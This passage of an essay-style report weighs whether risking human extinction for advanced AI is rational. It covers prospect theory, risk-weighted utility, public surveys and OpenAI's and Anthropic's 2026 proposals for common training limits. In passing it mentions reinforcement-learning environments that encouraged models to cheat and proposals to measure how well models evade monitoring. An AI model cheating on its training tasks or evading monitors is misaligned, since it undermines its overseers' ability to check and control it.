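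Several readers replied that expected utility already recommends the Kelly criterion to someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. If each additional Earth really is as good as the last, then staking everything in every round is correct by definition. The criterion's other attraction, one reader explained, is that over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed proportion. But the other bettor may still have a higher expected utility, because their rare wins may be enormous.

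The readers are right about this. Alexander's argument is good advice for people who already have roughly logarithmic utility, but it gives a risk-neutral utilitarian like Bankman-Fried no reason to change his mind.

Logarithmic utility also leads to a stronger conclusion than Alexander needs. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict Kelly bettor would refuse to stake everything even if the chance of losing were one in a trillion. The Kelly bettor treats ruin as infinitely bad, whereas Jones's log-utility society counts death as a finite loss and so accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction. The conclusion depends mostly on how bad extinction is, which can't be derived from the logarithm or the betting rule.

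Another reader thought the Kelly criterion supports AI research, because research consists of many small bets rather than one big button. In this reader's view, the chess program Stockfish and ChatGPT were bets that turned out well, so we should gradually bet more. This is sensible as long as each project can do only limited damage. A project that could kill everyone risks everything, however small its budget. A different reader noticed the more serious problem that a gambler can always leave the casino, whereas a developer who leaves still loses everything if somebody else's bet goes wrong.

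### Limits for everyone

OpenAI's proposals of November 2026 would have the other players stop at the same point. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they asked other leading developers to commit to the same.

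OpenAI gave its own experience as a reason. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost" and was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals had comparable standards. The careful developer in Polborn's game is in the same position, falling behind while the danger from everyone else remains. A limit that binds every developer removes this disadvantage and can also keep the risk below the level that competition would otherwise produce.

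For that to work, developers need a way to tell who has reached the limit. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses most of what the model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards.

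The Chinese site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives his main example. On OpenAI's measure, where lower scores reach a limit sooner, GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.902. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of overall capability, at 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. They could train a model so that its perplexity looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. The environments that Amodei said had encouraged cheating were used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this stage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In Polborn's terms,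 the developers would be equally strict about one restriction but keep competing by loosening another.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would put them closer to any limit than they are. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores also come from its own internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Verification is essential because a developer that secretly crosses the limit gains an advantage over everyone who respects it.

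Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He suggests placing outside auditors in the companies and delaying the use of each new model to develop its successor.

Sharing this information could have a drawback. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. AI companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant change is from each team knowing only its own capability to each knowing everyone's. For two teams with μ at 1, this change leaves the risk of disaster at 67% if enmity is 1 and lowers it from 56% to 42%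 if enmity is 0.5. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%. The model gives no general reason for companies to keep their scores secret, especially if publishing them makes an agreement possible.

OpenAI's text doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Amodei called for legislation in an essay published hours before Altman and Brockman's proposal. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but that Amodei thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Polborn's game supports this view, because if a voluntary limit is stricter than competition would produce, the most eager developer gains by breaking it, and then the others gain by breaking it too.

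Even a perfectly enforced limit would only postpone the gamble if the limit kept rising. Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and each decision to go further is another press of the button. If safeguards judged adequate still left a 2% risk of extinction each time, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 limits, as in Häggström's example, even if every developer obeyed the rules.

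## How people weigh small chances of catastrophe

According to premise 4, whoever holds the button maximises expected value, so a 2% risk of extinction counts exactly twice as much as a 1% risk. Most people don't weigh probabilities this way in ordinary gambles. The best-known account of how they do weigh them is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It describes how people choose rather than how they should choose.

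### Gains, losses and decision weights

In prospect theory, people judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size. The theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is moderate or large.

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated these effects by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. To the median student, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the gamble loses only $5 on average. A 95% chance of winning $100 was worth just $78. The students would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other 50% was a chance to win about $200.

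The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to the probabilities is

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k)

where p is the probability, w is its weight, and k is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. (If k were 1, every weight would equal its probability.) A 99% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.91, and a 1% chance of a loss gets about 0.04, four times its real size. Losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains.

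For the button, suppose the reference point is the present. Catastrophe is then a loss of S, and success is a gain of H − S. If values are otherwise linear, someone facing a 1% risk will press when

0.91 × (H − S) > 2.25 × 0.04 × S

Success therefore has to make the world about 10% better than it is now, roughly ten times the improvement that expected value requires.

| Risk of catastrophe | Improvement needed under expected value | Improvement needed under prospect theory |
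|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% (bottom of Chace's range) | 2% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% | 32% |
| 10% (Kim and Kruger) | 11% | 54% |
| 25% (top of Chace's range) | 33% | 116% |
| 49% (Cowen's second Earth) | 96% | 237% |

The difference is only about fivefold at a 10% risk and two-and-a-half-fold at 49%, because people exaggerate larger risks less.

The button also combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss, the two kinds of gamble that made the students most cautious. They avoided risk in 88% of their choices about likely gains and 80% of those about unlikely losses. They usually preferred to gamble when the gain was unlikely or the loss was likely.

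Cutting the risk of extinction from 11% to 10% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 1% to zero, but someone with the students' weights would value the second cut about four times as much. A developer whose safety research halved the risk from 10% to 5% would reduce the risk's weight by only about a third, so the public might not be very impressed.

### From $400 to extinction

The students chose between imaginary gambles for at most $400, and each got $25 for taking part, regardless of their choices. The fitted curve is also reliable only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that below that range, people may greatly overweight a small probability or ignore it.

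The tenfold figure is uncertain, as the students' answers at 1% show. The students considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, which is one and a half times the average loss of $2. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the equivalent sure loss was $14, three and a half times the average loss of $4. Calculated from these answers instead of the curve, the improvement needed to justify a 1% risk of catastrophe is about three and a half to eight times what expected value requires.

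The effect persists when the stakes are larger. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing where students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. They valued a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payout, about the same as the American students did. But that experiment only involved winning money, and three months' income is a far smaller stake than everyone's life.

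Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests suggests that changing the utility scale, perhaps by raising gamma in Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction, could not explain all this. They offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's stock market. The bet paid $25,000 if the Dow Jones index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. About two-thirds took the certain $25,000. When the researchers removed the $25,000 that both options paid if the index rose by less than 30 points, 77% chose the riskier option.

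Removing the same payment from both sides shouldn't change anyone's preference, whatever their utility scale, but 53% of the managers made this combination of choices. They apparently preferred the safe option because it was certain. If people feel the same way about human survival, a model like Jones's can't fully capture their attitude to the button, whatever value of gamma it uses.

### Measuring from a different starting point

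The reference point people use can matter more than how much they dislike losses. Suppose success would double the value of the present, so that the expected value breaks even at a 50% risk of catastrophe. Someone who measures gains and losses from the present could gain or lose the same amount, and by the 1992 estimates would accept a risk of up to about 21%.

An old person might instead see every further year as a bonus, so that even the present counts as a gain. Tversky and Kahneman found that people valued a sure $100 as much as a 71% chance of $200, so this person would accept a 29% risk. A third person already thinks of the doubled value as theirs. To them, refusing to press means a certain loss, and people will take large risks to avoid a certain loss. People judged a sure loss of $100 to be as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, so this person would accept a risk of up to 64%.

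All three people face the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Framing may help explain why Bostrom objects so strongly to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers the comparison with a patient who needs heart surgery. The roulette player risks a life that is otherwise safe, while the patient is already dying and might be saved. Whatever its merits as an argument, the surgery comparison encourages readers to treat death as the starting point, which makes people much more willing to gamble.

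### Why loss aversion isn't enough

Prospect theory greatly lowers the acceptable risk when the gain is modest. In the earlier one-step example with a gamma of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption improved life by 15% and justified a risk of up to 13%. With the students' weights and loss aversion, that limit drops to about 2%.

If the prize is Bostrom's 1,400 years of life, it makes almost no difference. Someone with 40 years left stands to gain 34 times what they could lose. Tversky and Kahneman's full model also counts each additional gain for slightly less, but the break-even risk stays at about 97%. At such odds success is the unlikely outcome, and people overweight unlikely gains too. This figure is outside the range where the model fits well, but any reasonable adjustment would leave the limit far above 25%.

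If Chace's audiences shared the students' attitudes and believed in the prize, most of them should have voted to press the button. Perhaps they didn't believe in the prize, or perhaps people react to extinction in ways that gambles for $400 can't reveal.

### Shows of hands

When Chace asks for a vote, a few people raise their hands for yes. Most of the audience laughs nervously, then gradually raises their hands for no. A surprising number don't vote at all, and Chace guesses they don't think the question is serious.

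This is the most direct evidence about the button, but it is rough. Chace reports no counts, and people in a lecture hall can see each other vote, so the slow rise of hands may partly be people following their neighbours. He also gives the risk as 2% to 25%. By the table above, someone who assumes a 2% risk needs the world to get 16% better, while someone who assumes 25% needs it to become more than twice as good. A "no" could therefore come from someone who would happily accept a 2% risk.

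Audiences can also be very unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event at Harvard about the dangers of AI. Before it began, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was between 40% and 60%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question in 2023, their median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI improved a lot between the two surveys, but much of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

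Häggström thinks Chace's majority is typical. He expects ordinary people to dismiss Bostrom's kind of calculation as crazy, though he admits his evidence is anecdotal. He says somebody should at least ask their permission before taking such a risk. A commenter on his blog disagreed, saying they would "absolutely" accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for good lives of 1,000 years for everyone, and would seriously consider 20%. They thought Häggström shouldn't take the result of a referendum for granted.

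They may both be right, because they have different gambles in mind. Häggström thinks it takes a lot of wishful thinking to put the real risk as low as 20%, let alone 1%. Chace's votes somewhat support his view at the odds that AI developers usually quote, but they are weak evidence about the commenter's gamble, which has a lower risk than any in Chace's range. The commenter suggested a study. A good one would ask each person privately about a single exact risk, which would vary from person to person.

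### How likely extinction has to be

In experiments on extinction, researchers have mostly asked people how bad it would be, or how much effort society should put into preventing it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next 100 years was 5%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become society's highest priority, they gave a median answer of 30%. In China the medians were 15% and 40%.

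This 30% isn't a break-even risk, because someone can think that healthcare deserves more money than preventing extinction and still be furious if a company adds a 5% risk of killing everyone. But the answers don't look much like the overweighting of small risks that prospect theory describes, since most people who see a 5% chance that everyone dies want to work on something else first.

The results also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order and just ahead of better transport. Chace's question also asks about extinction alone.

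Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds by giving some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. The training included practice problems about disasters such as volcanic eruptions, and the researchers told participants to use the method in their answers. Most learned it, with 85% getting at least two of the three problems right. But trained and untrained people had similar priorities, both averaging about −0.7 on a scale from −3 (strongly favour other issues) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction).

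The trained group did give a lower median estimate of extinction risk, 5% compared with 12% for the others. The training may have made people think harder about what is likely, or they may have already decided how much extinction mattered and adjusted their estimates to fit. In either case, they didn't set their priorities by multiplying probability by severity, which makes premise 4 less reliable for predicting how the public would vote on the button.

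A few of the answers imply accepting even more risk than Bankman-Fried would. About a quarter of the Americans said that extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and another 7% said it would be good. Someone who literally believes extinction is no worse than the present should press the button at almost any risk, as long as success would be an improvement. It seems unlikely that all of them would, because it is easier to be calm about human extinction in a questionnaire than about the deaths of your own family.

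### Does the survival of humanity count separately?

Charles Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people agree, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody thinks the last is the worst. The question is whether people also think going from 80% to 100% is worse than going from zero to 80%, even though it involves far fewer deaths.

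Among participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans thought the last step, to extinction, was worse than the first. This is usually taken to mean that people see extinction as little more than a very large number of deaths, but the result is compatible with giving extinction a good deal of extra weight. The last step involves a quarter as many deaths as the first, so someone who thinks each of those deaths is three times as bad, because humanity ends with them, would still judge the first step worse.

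Many participants also seem not to have thought about the future until someone mentioned it. When Schubert and colleagues told another British group that humanity could have a long future if it survived, the share who thought the final step was worse rose to 50%. It rose to 77% in a group who read that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way, with no wars, crime or depression.

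This complicates the usual argument for pressing the button. Advocates describe a wonderful future to make people more willing to press, which works if pressing is the only way to get there. In the experiment, humanity reached utopia simply by surviving. Anyone who expects that to happen will put a higher value on S and accept less risk. Talk of curing every disease may therefore make people more protective of humanity's future, unless they also believe the cures require superintelligence.

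### Fear of the unfamiliar

People fear some risks more than others of the same size. James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says in Broad and Metz's New York Times report *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. They think flying is more dangerous than driving, although it isn't. He expects AI to worry people greatly because they don't understand it or feel in control of it.

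If that's right, some of the opposition to the button would fade as people got used to AI, even if the danger stayed the same. But people seem to fear some other effects of AI more than extinction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked 1,100 people to rate things that AI might do within ten years. The average risk score for "destroys humanity" was 42%, compared with 68% for misuse by criminals, 67% for supervising our private lives and 65% for administering justice.

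People probably weighed how bad each outcome would be together with how likely it seemed, so their answers probably don't mean they consider an AI judge worse than the end of the world. They expected criminals to misuse AI but, on average, didn't expect it to destroy humanity. Loss of human control scored 57%, well above extinction, so Hammitt seems to be right that control matters to people. For many of them, though, extinction from AI may be one of the very small probabilities that Tversky and Kahneman say people sometimes ignore. People can't ignore it when answering Chace's question, which could explain how the same public can vote against the button and spend little time worrying about extinction.

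### Risk-takers and AI

In *Support for AI Development* (2026), the sociologist Jason Jones looked for a link between people's general attitude to risk and their attitude to AI. Since April 2024 he has surveyed 11 Americans a day at his own expense through the online platform Prolific, and by the end of May 2026 he had answers from 8,551. Participants say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", scored from −3 to +3, and rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

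Each extra point of willingness to take risks went with 0.203 points more support for AI. The boldest people therefore scored about two points higher on support than the most cautious, enough to separate people who agree from people with no clear opinion. Men's support was 0.67 points higher than women's on average, as large a difference as that associated with 3.3 extra points of willingness to take risks.

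The link is clear, but it has several possible explanations. Bold people may think AI is dangerous and support it anyway, or they may see less danger in it. The survey has no question about how likely participants think a catastrophe is, and no mention of extinction. Many supporters probably have a useful chatbot in mind. Someone can favour further development and still oppose pressing Chace's button.

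Attitudes to risk can't fully explain people's support. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30. Americans' boldness would have had to fall by 2.6 points in two years to explain this drop. It is much more likely that their beliefs about AI changed.

### Whether developers are different

The heads of AI companies press the button even though they don't seem to think it is safer than other people do. Growiec and Prettner note that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build AI. Those figures are higher than the median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023 and the 5% that Coleman's American participants gave for extinction from all causes. The questions covered different kinds of disaster and different periods, but if everyone had the same attitude to risk and expected the same prize, these three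 men should be among the most reluctant to continue.

Some of their employees may be less worried. Experts' estimates of the risk range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's practically zero. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who know least about the basic ideas of AI safety tend to be the least concerned. People like Amodei, however, have known the arguments for years. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that many in this group believed in the danger long before AI was powerful and now interpret every event in light of that belief.

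Disagreement about how much success would improve the world could explain the difference, even if nobody has an unusual appetite for risk. Suppose a founder and a member of the public both have the same attitudes as Tversky and Kahneman's students. The founder thinks the risk is 10% and that success would make the world twice as good. The other person thinks the risk is 5% and that success would make the world a quarter better. According to the table, the founder needs an improvement of 54%, so he or she presses the button. The other person needs 32%, so he or she refuses. Some evidence suggests that the public's expectations are this modest. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans what the future would be like if humanity survived, the average answer was only slightly better than the present.

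Developers may also feel differently from other people about the same odds. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which people often preferred a bet on their own area of expertise to a bet on pure chance with matching odds, even though the odds in their own field were vaguer. AI researchers who press the button are betting on their own field and partly on their own skill. Everyone else faces a risk that is new, hard to understand and controlled by someone else, which is the kind Hammitt says people fear most.

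Founders may also be bolder by temperament, since cautious people rarely start companies, but boldness in business is weak evidence about whether someone would press the button. The students who took more chances with gains were, if anything, slightly more cautious about losses, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk-seeking. The question Jason Jones used is supposed to measure such a trait, and other researchers have found that it predicts many kinds of risky behaviour. Even so, a founder who risked a career on a start-up with a 10% chance of success was gambling on an unlikely gain, which most people like to do, whereas the button offers a likely gain with a small chance of losing everything.

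Asking developers Chace's question, with one exact risk and a fully specified prize, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If they mostly voted no, like his audiences, their attitude to risk would be fairly ordinary. They would then have to be building for some reason the question leaves out, such as a more optimistic view of the real odds or the belief that a rival will press the button anyway.

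## Whether refusing a favourable gamble can be rational

Most people in Chace's audiences vote against pressing the button. Prospect theory may partly explain why, but it can't establish whether they are right. Someone who doubts the odds or the prize has an ordinary reason to refuse. It is harder to judge whether refusing is rational for someone who accepts both and agrees that pressing is better on average.

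Suppose catastrophe has a utility of 0, the present 1 and success 1.2, and pressing the button carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Pressing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, compared with 1 for not pressing. The gamble is favourable at any risk below 16.7%, which is well above the assumed 10%.

### What the axioms require

The main argument that refusing is irrational goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 proposed conditions, or axioms, that a rational person's preferences should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

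- Completeness: given any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you prefer pressing to waiting, and waiting to a permanent ban, you prefer pressing to a permanent ban.
- Continuity: if you rank success above the present and the present above catastrophe, some gamble between success and catastrophe is exactly as good to you as the present. For the button, this means that you have a break-even risk.
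- Independence: if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it when a coin toss might replace both with the same third outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms must rank gambles by expected utility, on some scale of utility.

The theorem doesn't show that refusing the gamble is a mistake, because the utilities come from the person's own preferences. If someone who satisfies the axioms refuses a 10% risk, then success has a utility below 1.11 for them. We can accuse them of ignoring their own values only if the 1.2 measures something besides their willingness to gamble, such as how much well-being success would bring.

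Even then, the axioms don't require anyone to maximise expected well-being, since they allow utility to rise more slowly than well-being does. Bankman-Fried felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about society's welfare, but this needs a further argument. In what follows, the figure of 1.2 already accounts for any diminishing returns, so they can't justify refusing the gamble.

The axioms are also open to dispute. Completeness requires that a person can compare any two options, but someone might be unable to compare the present with a world without ageing or disease. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think rationality doesn't require completeness. But a person who can't compare the options has no clear reason to refuse the gamble, so independence matters more here. The money managers violated independence when they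 changed their choice after researchers removed the same $25,000 from both options, and some philosophers think they were entitled to do so.

### Many small bets and one large one

Another argument for maximising expected value is that it gives better results in the long run. Imagine a bet with the button's odds and ratio of gain to loss: a 90% chance of winning $20 and a 10% chance of losing $100. You might reasonably be nervous about one round, but over 100 rounds you would gain $800 on average, with only about a 2% chance of ending up behind. If you refuse each round because it is risky, you give up an almost certain profit.

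This argument fails for the button because humanity can't recover from extinction the way a gambler can win back a lost $100 on later bets. The problem is clearest with a button that has a 99.99% chance of destroying the world and a 0.01% chance of making it slightly more than 10,000 times better. Pressing it has a higher expected value than not pressing it, but would almost certainly kill everyone.

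The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility" raises a similar objection about ordinary life. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so it isn't clear why the average result of making the same choice endlessly should guide them.

A defender could reply by imagining many planets instead of many rounds. If a thousand isolated planets each pressed a button like ours, about 900 would succeed, and their total value would almost certainly rise from 1,000 to around 1,080. An impartial observer who cared only about the total should be pleased. But the people on each planet still have only one button and one future. Without the long-run argument, the case for pressing rests on the axioms, which apply to single choices as much as to repeated ones.

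### Squaring the chance of success

Lara Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) summarises a theory that drops the independence axiom. In her view, a rational choice depends on how good the outcomes are, how likely they are, and the person's attitude to risk. Two people who agree about the outcomes and the odds can therefore choose differently without either making a mistake.

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome, since you are certain to get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on your chance of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the chance, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person uses a weight smaller than the chance. In Buchak's example, the weight is the square of the chance, so a 90% chance gets a weight of 81%.

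For the button, the worst outcome is 0 and there is a 90% chance of gaining 1.2. Pressing is therefore worth 0.81 × 1.2, or 0.97, and this person refuses. With squared chances, the break-even risk is

p = 1 − √(S/H)

which is 8.7% here, down from 16.7%.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) gives an example in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* of why refusing a favourable gamble might be reasonable. Sheila is a birdwatcher who gets as much pleasure from each new species as from the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems sensible, and diminishing pleasure can't be the reason. If Sheila weights the 100 species by the square of their probability, a quarter instead of a half, the second reserve is worth only 25 species to her.

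The table applies the same squared weights to the gambles from the beginning of the report. The game show has three possible outcomes. Opening a briefcase gives a 95% chance of at least keeping the present and a 30% chance of improving on it, so opening one is worth 0.95² × S + 0.30² × (H − S).

| Version | Value of success needed under expected utility | Value needed with squared chances |
|---|---|---|
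| Chace, 2% to 25% risk | 1.02 to 1.33 times the present | 1.04 to 1.78 times |
| Kim and Kruger, 10% risk | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| Game show | 1.17 times | 2.08 times |
| Cowen's second Earth | 1.96 times | 3.84 times |
| *Mourning a life without AI* | 5 times | 38 times |

When the risk is low, the improvement needed roughly doubles. It rises far more when success is unlikely, as in the last row, because squaring a 15% chance gives it a weight of only about 2%.

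Bostrom's prize of 1,400 years is 35 times what people now have, so squaring the chance of success lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 83%. To refuse a 25% risk for that prize, someone would have to raise the chance of success to at least the 13th power. If Sheila were that cautious, she would rather be sure of seeing one new bird than have an even chance of seeing a hundred. Buchak's theory can justify refusing a gamble for a modest improvement, but it does little to justify a refusal by someone who believes in the 1,400 years and cares only about years of life.

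### Changing plans and avoiding evidence

Dropping independence has a drawback. Suppose a coin is tossed before anyone can press the button. If it lands heads, success arrives whatever anyone does. If it lands tails, the person who squares the chances can press the same button as before, at a 10% risk.

Before the toss, planning to press after tails gives a 95% chance of success, worth 1.083. Planning to refuse is worth 1.05, so they plan to press. Once the coin lands tails, they face the original gamble and refuse it. They might pay a small fee before the toss to switch from refusing to pressing, then pay again after tails to switch back. If the coin lands heads, the first fee was wasted, so they lose money either way.

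Buchak discusses this kind of charge and concludes that none of the arguments shows that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. One possible defence is that someone who expects to change their mind won't pay the first fee. They avoid the loss but can't carry out the plan they liked best.

The theory also leads people to avoid useful evidence. Suppose a free safety test is equally likely to lower the estimated risk from 10% to 8% or raise it to 12%. The person who squares the chances would press after the good result and refuse after the bad one. Before the test, this plan carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance of keeping things as they are and a 46% chance of success. Its value is 0.96, less than the 1 they get by refusing without a test, so they would turn the test down.

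Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) note in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the theory is well known to sometimes recommend avoiding free information, and that Buchak defends this because the information may be misleading. In this example, an encouraging test result could lead to extinction. Still, most people who want developers to be cautious also want them to run safety tests, especially free ones.

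Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a case about useful abilities. Two planets have a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias and a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, and a person who squares the chances thinks that gamble is slightly worse than extinction. This person can end civilisation on their own planet now, or wait for an even chance of being able to end it on both. They would use that ability if they had it, but the theory ranks waiting well below acting now, at −15.5 against −2 if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100.

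These objections show that a person who refuses a gamble for Buchak's reason will sometimes have to distrust their own later choices. That is a serious weakness in a rule meant to guide decisions about AI over many years, but it doesn't prove that refusing a single 10% gamble is irrational.

### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

So far, refusing has been the cautious choice because extinction was the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers a worse one, in which humanity survives for a billion years but most people live in unremitting pain, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The other possibilities are a long happy future, a middling one, and extinction within a century.

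He then imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure the long happy future, while the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Efforts to keep humanity alive also make the long miserable future somewhat more likely, because that future also requires humanity to survive. On plausible assumptions, a donor who maximises expected utility should prefer the Happy Future Fund, but a sufficiently risk-averse donor should prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

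A simplified example shows why. Suppose that survival gives humanity a 10% chance of the long happy future, worth 100, and a 1% chance of the miserable one, worth −100, and that every other outcome is about as good as extinction, worth 0. Survival then has an expected utility of 9. With squared chances, the happy future gets a weight of 1%, but the miserable future gets almost 2%, because the 99% chance of avoiding it gets a weight of only 98%. This makes survival worth about −1, slightly less than extinction. Survival is better than extinction again if the chance of the miserable future is below about 0.5%.

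For someone who reasons this way, refusing to press the button is no longer clearly the safe option. They should worry less about an AI that kills everyone painlessly than about one that keeps people alive and miserable. Whether they press depends on how AI would change the chance of each outcome, which the simple version of the thought experiment doesn't specify.

Pettigrew also argues that a donor who isn't risk-averse may have to choose as if they were, because morality requires giving extra weight to the cautious people a decision affects. He compares the donor to the leader of a group of hikers roped together, who should turn back if some of the group would want to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent better explains why the leader should turn back. They also point out that our choices affect which future people exist and how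 cautious they are, so there is no fixed group whose attitudes we could follow.

Their practical reply is stronger. A donor who fears a miserable future can work against totalitarianism, war and factory farming rather than for extinction. Shifting probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one is better whatever someone's attitude to risk. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and violent methods could cause the suffering they were meant to prevent. Someone who rushed to build dangerous AI in the hope of quick extinction might instead leave humanity alive but powerless.

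This is a good reason not to fund the Quiet End Foundation, but it doesn't remove the judgement that survival is worse than extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to find his conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it. Anyone who thinks a 10% chance of a wonderful future is worth a 1% chance of a terrible one has a reason to reject squared weights, at least for decisions about humanity's survival.

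### Rules against any chance of the worst

A stricter rule, maximin, would forbid pressing the button at any risk. It recommends the option with the best worst outcome, and decision theorists usually discuss it for cases where nobody knows the odds. If refusing guarantees the present, maximin rules out pressing even at a risk of one in a trillion, however good success would be. This violates continuity, because no risk above zero is small enough to make pressing as good as refusing.

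Such a rule would be paralysing in ordinary life. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of a paper on tiny probabilities, observes that a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but staying at home and running out of toilet paper would be unreasonably timid. If the chance of dying on the trip is one in ten million, and a life is valued at the usual $10 million, the risk costs $1. Maximin would forbid the trip even if you were going to collect a million dollars. It would also forbid driving to work or taking an antibiotic that very occasionally causes a fatal allergic reaction.

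You could also die at home, so the worst outcome is the same whether you stay in or go out, and maximin favours neither. The same is true of the button, because humanity could go extinct without AI. To favour refusing, the rule would have to rank options by the chance of extinction and use benefits only to break ties. Someone who treated their own death this way would stay indoors whenever that lowered their chance of dying, even by one in a billion.

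Applied to humanity, the rule would forbid more than AI. Before physicists at CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, the chemist Otto Rössler went to court over the possibility that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it utterly impossible. Under the rule, they could never have turned the collider on unless it also made humanity safer in some other way.

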